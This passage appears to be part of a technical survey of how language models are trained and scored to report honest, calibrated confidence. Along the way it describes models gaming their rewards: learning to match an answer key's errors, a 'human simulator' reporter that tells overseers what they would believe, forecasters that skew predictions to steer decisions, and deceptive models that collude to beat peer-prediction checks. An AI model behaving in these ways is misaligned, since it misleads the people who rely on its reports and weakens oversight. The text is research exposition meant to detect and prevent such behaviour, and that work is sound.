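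They then asked the model for a probability and averaged the reward over all thresholds. With suitable scaling, the average is exactly the RLCR reward. At 0% confidence the model abstains at every threshold, whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can't gain by deliberately answering wrong.

Tan and colleagues proved that any weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that meets the weak form of their conditions, in which ties are allowed. They also proved that every smooth reward that meets those conditions is a weighted sum of threshold games, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. A developer can therefore choose a safe reward by deciding which thresholds matter most.

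The averaged reward worked much better than the stated thresholds. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Training with the averaged reward gave a smoothed ECE of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.560 and 0.79 when training for correctness alone. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% against 36.1%.

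A reward based on one overall probability does little to make the confidence in each step accurate. In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step of a solution, and the reward used the product of these numbers. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be about right for a bad solution even though 80% is far too high for the faulty steps. Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product gave the model a reason to single out the weakest step. The error of the step confidences fell from 0.456 in the original model to 0.311 with the product and 0.258 with the lowest confidence.

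### Several candidate answers

A single answer with a probability leaves out the probabilities the model would give to other answers. The constant bonus that Shuford and colleagues used also works for tests where a student lists several answers with a probability for each. If each answer gets its own Brier score and the bonus is one point, a student who reports honest probabilities earns, on average, the sum of their squares.

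In the bridge example, the model assigns a probability of 60% to 1937 and 30% to 1936. Listing both years earns 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, while listing only 1937 earns 0.36. A candidate that is sure to be wrong adds nothing. The scoring therefore rewards including every plausible answer but does not reward padding the list with impossible ones.

Models trained on one answer at a time can give competing answers confidences that add up to more than 100%, even though only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues tested for this by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the average confidence in each different answer. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than those of the model trained for correctness alone.

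### Training the confidence token directly

Reinforcement learning has to try out reports and see how they score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, the unit of text it writes. After the model has answered, their program reads off its probability for every number from 0 to 100 that it could state as its confidence. The loss is the average Brier loss over those numbers:

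loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the model's probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the answer is right with probability p, the number nearest to p has the lowest expected Brier loss. For a probability of 0.667, that is 67. The total loss is a weighted average of the losses for all the numbers, so the model minimises it by putting all its weight on the nearest number. The loss scores the model's confidence in an answer it has already written, so unlike a pure Brier reward over the whole response, it does not directly reward changing the answer.

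Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them there and on four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before → after | Average ECE on four new datasets, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |

The loss has the same optimum for all three models, but Qwen stayed far from it even on the kind of question used in its training. The theorem guarantees that the right number has the lowest expected loss, but a limited amount of training may not reach that number.

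### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

The training algorithm can also push a model away from honest reports, even when the reward is strictly proper. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does this because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward before dividing. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

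Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains two reports, 80% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% report does better by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it does not, so on average it does worse by 0.01. But with only two rewards, dividing by their standard deviation gives the better report +1 and the worse one −1, however large or small the difference between them. The 90% report now gets +1 80% of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.6. The same calculation would favour 95% over 90%, and so on up to the highest number available.

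Larger groups keep some information about the size of the differences, but the bias remains. When most reports are high, their rewards are close together if the event happens and far apart if it does not. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for it. The bias gets stronger as the reports become more extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal model that only had to learn how often the outcome was yes in each of 20 categories, with the logarithmic score as its reward. After GRPO training, it reported 99% for every category where the true probability was above one half and 1% for every category where it was below. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect cells.

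| Algorithm | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO are two other common algorithms that don't divide by the spread. All four algorithms had almost the same accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

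This is strong evidence against the division when a model forecasts outside events, where every report in a group is scored against the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the size of the bias may differ. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both trained without the division.

### Unequal penalties and weak incentives

A strictly proper reward can still penalize overconfidence very little. Under the strictly proper reward from Tan and colleagues that is most lenient towards overconfidence, a model that is right 40% of the time loses only about 0.02 in expected reward by stating 80% confidence instead of 40%, compared with 0.16 under RLCR's reward. Gemma trained on this reward was right 43% of the time and stated an average confidence of 82%.

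RLCR's reward gives a model little incentive to try questions it will probably get wrong. A model that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns p² on average. Trying to answer a question with a 20% chance of success therefore earns only 0.04 more than giving up, compared with 0.20 more under plain accuracy. When Qwen3 4B trained on RLCR's reward, it declined 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% after training for correctness alone, and its accuracy on them was 18.9% instead of 21.3%. Halving the weight on the Brier term would raise the gain from trying to 0.12, but it would also halve the penalty for a dishonest report.

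A reward that gives the model no reason to answer wrongly can still reduce its accuracy. Training with another such reward from Tan and colleagues, which is strictly proper and penalizes overconfident errors especially harshly, reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

### New kinds of questions

The theorems describe the best report for each question, but training adjusts reports only on the questions it uses. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the six other datasets. That is less than half the correctness-only model's error, but it still means an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Results on HotpotQA also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

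An average over datasets can hide large differences between them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, all the methods were about 90% accurate. The correctness-only model states 85% to 100% confidence on almost every question in any dataset, so it looked well calibrated on this one by coincidence.

Reinforcement learning may be a poor choice where calibration matters more than accuracy. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* compares reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. Fine-tuning improved performance less but gave much better calibration, even on data that differed from the training data. By the time a reinforcement-trained model writes its decision, its reasoning has already determined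 what the decision will be, so the probability of the decision token is a poor indicator of whether the decision is right. Adjusting those probabilities directly during training reduced ECE by up to 9 percentage points at about the same accuracy.

Wu and colleagues ran the hardest test of transfer by giving SimpleQA's obscure factual questions to their model trained only on maths. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 for the original model, so its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. They regard this as evidence that models can learn calibration separately from facts. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its smoothed calibration error was still 0.459, down from 0.821. Its Brier loss was 0.341, whereas stating 6% confidence every time would have given 0.055. Training on maths improved how the model ranked its answers, but it was still far too confident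 on the new subject.

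## When the answer key is not the truth

Every reward in the previous section depends on judging whether an answer is right. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that an evaluator recognises them. In practice the evaluator is a person, a program, another model or an answer key, and all of these are sometimes wrong.

A strictly proper score has its best expected value when a forecaster reports the probability of the event that determines the score. When a language model is scored against an answer key, that event is its answer matching the label. The model therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability of a match, even when this differs from the probability that its answer is true.

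Suppose a model is 95% sure that a statement is true, but 90% sure that the answer key marks it false, perhaps because the statement contradicts a popular myth. These are its Brier losses for two possible reports.

| Report | Key says true (10% likely) | Key says false (90% likely) | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The score is still proper, but only relative to the label. Asking the model for "the truth" in the prompt doesn't change this, because the score depends only on the report and the label. If the model also chooses its answer, as under RLCR, its best strategy is to call the statement false with 90% confidence. The expected reward is then 0.81, compared with 0.01 for calling it true with the matching confidence of 10%.

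### Random and systematic errors

Random errors in a key do limited damage. Suppose that 5% of the labels on a true-or-false test are wrong, and the model cannot predict which. If it believes a statement with probability p, the chance that the key says "true" is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

The best report is 94% for a belief of 99% and still 50% for a belief of 50%. Higher beliefs still lead to higher reports, and a scorer who knows the answer key's error rate can reverse the formula to recover the beliefs.

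Systematic errors in the answer key are those a model can predict from the question. No formula can correct for them, because the best-scoring reports may be very different for two statements that the model believes equally strongly. A model can also improve its score by learning the key's errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that knows every right answer and reports it with certainty has a Brier loss of 0.05. If it can't predict which labels are wrong, reporting each right answer with 95% confidence lowers the loss to 0.0475. If it can predict every error, it can match the key and lower the loss to zero.

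Whether an error in the answer key is random depends on the forecaster. Probably nobody can predict a typing mistake, but a model that has learned what people commonly believe can predict where annotators will repeat a myth. A more capable model may be able to predict more of the errors.

Systematic errors are also hard to detect automatically. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of scanned documents used to train classifiers. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. A standard detection method, which trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns low probability, estimated the error rate at 2% to 6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. Where many labels were wrong in the same way, the model had learned the errors and assigned them high probability.

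### Error rates in keys and graders

Errors are common in the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, cites estimates that at least 3.3% of labels across ten standard test sets are wrong and that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Wrong answers in the key limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a similar exam in Arabic, to about 96%.

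These errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model gets 95% of the questions right, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, about half of the answers that the key marks wrong are right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts who re-graded physics benchmarks found an even higher share, blaming the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 audited cases on three benchmarks drawn from public sources. That share applies only to the audited cases and is not an overall error rate. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%.

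On two of the three public-source benchmarks, rule-based graders caused most of the errors. On the third, which added a language model as a judge, the benchmark itself caused 18 of the 22 errors.

Errors in an answer key do not always change how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 medical questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed or every model failed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, still rejected it for 125 questions. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two or three points and left their order unchanged, except that two tied models separated. But on 94 questions where no model matched the key, at least eight models gave the same non-key answer, and the audit rejected the key for 59 of them. An AI auditor may share the models' misconceptions, so doctors would need to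 confirm these verdicts.

A model can lose points for choosing the better answer when the answer key is wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used AI arbitrators to check the test labels of HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. On the 191 labels the arbitrators judged wrong, three models trained for helpful behaviour disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time.

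A model that has adapted to a benchmark's answer key is likely to agree with the key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious labels by comparing many models' results on each question. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. One leading reward model, a type of model that grades answers during training, agreed with the detected errors 78% of the time, while its peers averaged 38%. That model may have seen the test data or become over-optimised for the benchmark.

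### Eliciting latent knowledge

An answer key can also be wrong because the people who write it lack information that the model has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences end with the diamond replaced by a convincing fake. The predictor must represent the swap somehow, since it forecasts the footage correctly.

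A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal information about the room into an answer, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the footage.

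The translator and the simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so no score based on answers and labels, proper or not, can distinguish them in those cases. When a fake diamond looks real, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there. If the training data includes even one such case in which the labeller was fooled, the simulator scores better. If the labels are perfect, the two only tie, and training might produce either one.

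### Better labels and questions that resolve themselves

One reply is to improve the labels by having a person plan the tampering and then label the result, so that the label reflects what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. That reporter would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training the assistants to explain everything the predictor knows might take far more computation than training the predictor.

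Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person could be mistaken. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, they estimate that training could tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Standard test sets have an estimated error rate of 3.3%, which is 330 times 1 in 10,000.

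In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) train on imperfect feedback but describe its quality to the model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge simple sums, rewarding it for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. At test time, the prompt described a stricter evaluator than any in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions.

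Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The descriptions were also accurate because the researchers had designed the flawed reward themselves. A developer who doesn't know where the labellers are wrong could not describe their errors as precisely.

Another reply is to use questions that events will settle, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or who will win a match. The label then comes from the outcome, so a predictor gains nothing by imitating an annotator's opinion. This removes a large source of systematic error, provided that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. But the scorer still learns the outcome through an instrument or a record. In the vault example, a predictor can forecast the camera's footage perfectly without anyone learning whether the diamond is real. Many questions people care about, including whether someone has tampered with the record,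 may never resolve in public.

### Consistency checks and probes of internal states

Answers that merely imitate human judgement may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the vault is about to perform an operation that looks innocent but helps corrupt the camera. The predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the footage will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the operation would consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time.

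The simulator almost never reports both explanations, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If its reports of the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time, but it does so only 0.5% of the time. The direct translator's answers do not have this negative correlation, so penalising it would favour the translator.

A reporter trained with this penalty could still simulate a person and then adjust its answers to remove the correlation, and training would reward it for looking consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, though they call their argument far from watertight. A different proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would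 find plausible.

Researchers could also bypass the reporter and examine the predictor directly. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, reading it is easy. They would still have to rule out that it tracks whether a person would think the diamond is there, which they might do by studying its connections to other neurons. The problem is harder when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internal state. With a complicated enough interpretation, researchers can find the structure they are looking for even if it isn't there, so they again need a way to test which interpretation is right.

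A probe trained on labels can learn the labels' errors. The earlier experiment steered a model's stated confidence towards an internal estimate and measured calibration against an answer key, so it cannot show that the estimate follows the truth where the key is wrong.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to score answers without a key. Each member of a group answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, where the predicted share is a geometric average of the members' predictions. Each prediction is also scored by a logarithmic rule.

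The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a group call a popular belief false, but the predicted share was only 20%. Calling it false then earns ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, while calling it true earns ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29, even though the majority gave that answer.

Honesty can be the best strategy because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 80% or 40% of a large group believe a statement, with equal odds. A believer expects 67% of the others to believe it, and a disbeliever expects 50%. If everyone else is honest, these are the expected scores for each answer.

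| Private opinion | Answering "true" | Answering "false" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Believes the statement | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Does not believe it | −0.19 | 0.11 |

This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. But if everyone gives the opposite of their opinion and predicts accordingly, they get the same scores as if they had all been honest.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a 3-billion-parameter model that tended to adopt its users' opinions. For each true-or-false question, the group was 64 responses sampled from the model, each with an answer and a prediction. After training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers.

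In a large group, a response that copies the user provably has a lower expected reward than an honest one, but this does not guarantee that training will make copying rarer. If every response in a group confidently agrees with the user, they all get zero reward, and the training algorithm has nothing to correct. Two runs collapsed to a single answer in this way.

The theory may not explain the improvement. Two variants of the serum that also have honest equilibria did not reduce the copying, but a simpler method that gives larger rewards for rare answers and collects no predictions did. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward for rare answers is responsible.

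Even if the method works as intended, it recovers only what the model believes. A model that believes a myth would get its best expected score by repeating it.

### Peer prediction between models

The serum belongs to a broader family of methods called peer prediction, which score an answer by how much it helps to predict someone else's. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a model called the expert, often much smaller than the model being scored, reads that model's answer and then predicts a third model's answer. If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the third model's answer from 10% to 40%, the first model receives a score of ln 4, or about 1.39. The expert can also be scored, using the logarithmic rule.

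If all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff, though this doesn't rule out collusion.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then recovered most of its lost accuracy by training it on peer-prediction scores computed with an expert of only 135 million parameters. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones mislead it more.

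Collusion remained a problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method punished a single deceiver but rewarded deceivers once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the method still favoured honesty when two of the four participants were deceivers, and gave mixed results when three were.

The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for truthfulness benchmarks, many of which test general knowledge. Models that learned the same myth from similar training data can predict each other's mistakes. Simple agreement can mislead too. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small models came to agree confidently on false claims after exchanging views.

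### Whether stated confidence is a belief

All these methods are meant to recover a belief, but a model's verbalised confidence may not express one. It could be a separate output that training has adjusted until it scores well. A model might learn to write 90% on arithmetic questions and 40% on questions about obscure people. If its answers are correct at those rates, the numbers are calibrated and somewhat informative, even if nothing else the model does depends on them.

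A model's stated confidence can leave out information that its other self-assessments provide about its chance of being right. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort or ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. Choosing the best single rating for each model raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and learned combinations of all seven ratings did better than confidence alone.

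This is fairly strong evidence that stated confidence is an incomplete summary. The number could still be connected to a belief, because people also express their beliefs imprecisely on a ten-point scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring. RLCR's inconsistent confidences for rival answers do not settle the question either, because human beliefs are often inconsistent too.

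A better test of whether a model's stated probability expresses a belief would be whether the same estimate guides its other behaviour, such as checking its work or declining to answer. For scoring alone, this hardly matters, because training can move the number towards how often the model's answers match the labels whether or not it expresses a belief. It matters more when the questions change, because a number that depends on the style or topic of the training questions could be badly wrong on other questions.

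### Honest reports without knowledge

Perfect labels and honest reports don't give a model information it lacks. Suppose a model gets 60% of the answers right on the 100-question test but can't distinguish the easy questions from the hard ones. Its honest report is 0.6 every time, and by its own beliefs no other report has a better expected score. These reports don't help a user decide which answers to trust. The model in the running example can improve on a constant 0.6 because it has information that a constant report leaves out.

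## Forecasts that change outcomes, contests, and selection among many models

Even when every label is correct, a strictly proper score can reward the wrong report if people act on the forecast and so change the event, or if only the top scorer wins a prize. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many models also rewards luck, even if every forecast is honest.

### Forecasts that influence events

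Suppose the probability of an event is 0.2 plus half the reported probability. Only a report of 0.4 matches the probability it produces, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected Brier loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For any report r, the expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.5r)(1 − r)² + (0.8 − 0.5r)r² = 0.2 + 0.1r

so the best report is 0, with a loss of 0.20. By saying 0%, the forecaster makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict. She also knows that her report is wrong, because the event will still happen one time in five.

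In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how far the best-scoring report can be from a self-consistent one. A report is self-consistent if it equals the forecaster's belief once she has made it. They proved that if the function from reports to probabilities is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no events under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the report's influence on the probability times the report's distance from one half. These are the values when the self-consistent report is 0.4, as in the example.

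| Influence (rise in probability per unit of report) | Best report | Resulting probability | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.053 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Weak influence does little harm here, but the gap grows quickly as influence increases. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the result of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The average distance between the best report and the self-consistent report was 0.15.

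For yes-or-no events, a different proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the penalty for a given error then varies enormously, for example between probabilities near one half and probabilities near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

Self-consistent reports can also be harmful. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely. Under their formula for how readers react, the report with the lowest expected loss is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected loss of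 0.054. Among reports that make a run unlikely, the lowest expected loss is about 0.078.

Training avoids the problem if it treats the outcomes as fixed. In the opening example, a report of 0.8 gives the event a probability of 0.6. If the model then learns to report 0.6, the probability falls to 0.5. Reporting 0.5 lowers it to 0.45, and further updates move both the report and the probability towards 0.4. Ordinary training on past events treats outcomes as fixed because the model's reports can't change them. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model could still learn to compare reports by the score each would bring, or that developers could select models whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable.

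*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a class of scores that discourages manipulation for yes-or-no events. Hudson instead proposes using competition between forecasters.

### Zero-sum scores for conditional forecasts

If a forecast affects events only through someone's decision, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each option. This stops the forecast from changing the probability of success under a given option, but it gives the forecaster a reason to steer the choice.

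Hudson repeats an example from earlier work, which we recast here as a manager choosing between two projects. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose the better project and expects a log loss of 0.69. If she says that the better project has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the other one, so her false forecast is never tested and her expected loss falls to 0.56.

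Under Hudson's joint score, each forecaster receives her own proper score minus the average score of the others. Two honest forecasters both get zero whichever project the manager picks, so neither gains if he picks one that is easier to predict. Suppose one of them gives the better project 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%. If the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each project, he still picks the better one, and the liar's expected joint score is −0.22. If both say 20%, either can raise her expected score by 0.22 by switching to the truth.

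The guarantee requires at least two forecasters who all know the true probabilities, and a suitable decision rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each option. In every equilibrium, the decision maker then takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. For the options not taken, forecasters do no worse by being honest than by lying, but may do no better. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores can provide this guarantee if the rules treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike.

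The least realistic condition is that the forecasters all know the truth. If they make independent mistakes, a manager who always believes the most favourable forecast will tend to choose a project that one of them has overrated. In Hudson's toy experiment, with eight actions and eight outcomes, the result held despite random differences between two copies of the same model. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision, and their forecasts across all actions became less accurate overall. Zero-sum training improved the forecasts and removed steering that a model had already learned. But nobody appears to have shown this with a language model and real decisions.

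### Contests with one prize

When only the winner of a forecasting contest gets a prize, forecasters can gain by exaggerating their probabilities. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier loss rises only from 0.160 to 0.172. Her rival can respond by reporting 92%, and the two can keep raising their reports towards 100%.

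The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster may want to understate what she knows, even over a long list of events, where organisers often assume honesty is the best strategy. Suppose she knows that each of 25 independent events has an 80% chance, while her rivals say 50% every time. If she reports 80%, she wins when at least 17 events happen, which has a 95% chance. If she reports 65%, she needs only 15, and her chance of winning rises to 99%. She gives up some of her expected lead for a better chance of winning.

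In their setting this incentive survives any number of events, but it can become very small. With 250 events, the honest forecaster in the example would win almost every time, so hedging could hardly help her. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly truthful if both are unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better. Large fields are more worrying. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds that when there are many forecasters relative to the number of events, they bet on particular outcomes, and whoever guesses right wins.

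Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1, and each forecaster's chance rises with her own proper score. In the first example, if the score is one minus the Brier loss, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she reports 80% and a 49.9% chance if she reports 91%.

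The lottery restores the incentive to report honestly but hardly rewards skill, since no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most of them. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this can take hundreds of events. If one forecaster reports like the honest model in the running example and the other always says 60%, the honest one has a 54% chance of winning each lottery. She takes the prize about 80% of the time after 100 questions and 97% after 500. Comparing Brier losses directly would almost always pick her after 100.

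The second version's guarantee of rewarding honesty also requires forecasters to believe that the events are independent. Many real questions have related outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that had to forecast political and economic events of 2025 in September 2024. Many answers depended on who would win the US presidential election, so a system that assumed one winner throughout had about an even chance of doing extremely well.

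They make this precise with a hidden coin. Every later event has a probability of 2/3 if the coin lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails. These are the average log losses on a long series of events.

| Report on every event | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins. This matters even if no model gambles deliberately, because when a developer tests many models with different biases, one will probably be overconfident in the direction that events happened to take. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet like this. They recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates, so that one election cannot decide the result of every test.

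### Choosing questions and dates

Forecasters who can choose their questions can win more easily by picking easy ones. Models have this choice when a quiz scores only the questions they attempt. If a forecaster knows only base rates and answers only questions about events with a 5% chance, her expected Brier loss is 0.0475. She would look much better than an expert who answers questions about events with a 50% chance and cuts the loss from 0.25 to 0.15.

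Forecasters can also improve their expected scores by waiting. Suppose a match looks even a month ahead, and by the day before, injuries have made one team or the other a 90% favourite. A forecaster who reports a month ahead has an expected loss of 0.25, while one who waits until the day before has an expected loss of 0.09. If the score ignored forecast dates, the forecaster who waited would appear more skilled even if the two were equally good.

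The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same questions and deadline. Failing that, the scorer can subtract the forecaster's loss from that of a crowd forecast made at the same time. If the crowd's forecast is c and the forecaster honestly reports her belief p, she expects to gain (c − p)² on that question. This is never negative, so she has no reason to skip a question if the scorer adds up the gains. If the scorer averages them instead, she does best by answering only the questions where she disagrees most with the crowd. Paleka and colleagues also favour measuring how much a model outperforms human forecasters, because a model that can look up the crowd's forecast can match human performance by copying it.

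### The luck of the winner

A developer who keeps the best of many models creates a contest even if no model knows about it. Suppose 50 models are all as good as the honest model in the running example, and the developer tests them on 500 questions. An honest model loses 0.01 or 0.81 on a question from the easiest group, 0.16 or 0.36 on one from the middle group, and 0.64 or 0.04 on one from the hardest. Over all three groups, the loss on a single question has a mean of 0.156 and a standard deviation of 0.217. The average over 500 questions therefore has a standard deviation of

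0.217/√500 = 0.0097

The best of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, so the winner's average loss on the test will be too low by about 2.25 × 0.0097 = 0.022. It will be about 0.134 on the test and 0.156 on new questions.

An advantage of 0.022 is large enough to mislead. The version of the model that exaggerates its beliefs has a true loss of 0.172, but the best of 50 such versions would score about 0.142, better than a typical honest model. Using four times as many questions would halve the winner's advantage. The advantage is also smaller when models succeed and fail on the same questions, because shared luck does not favour any of them. If the correlation between their losses is 0.75, it falls to about 0.011.

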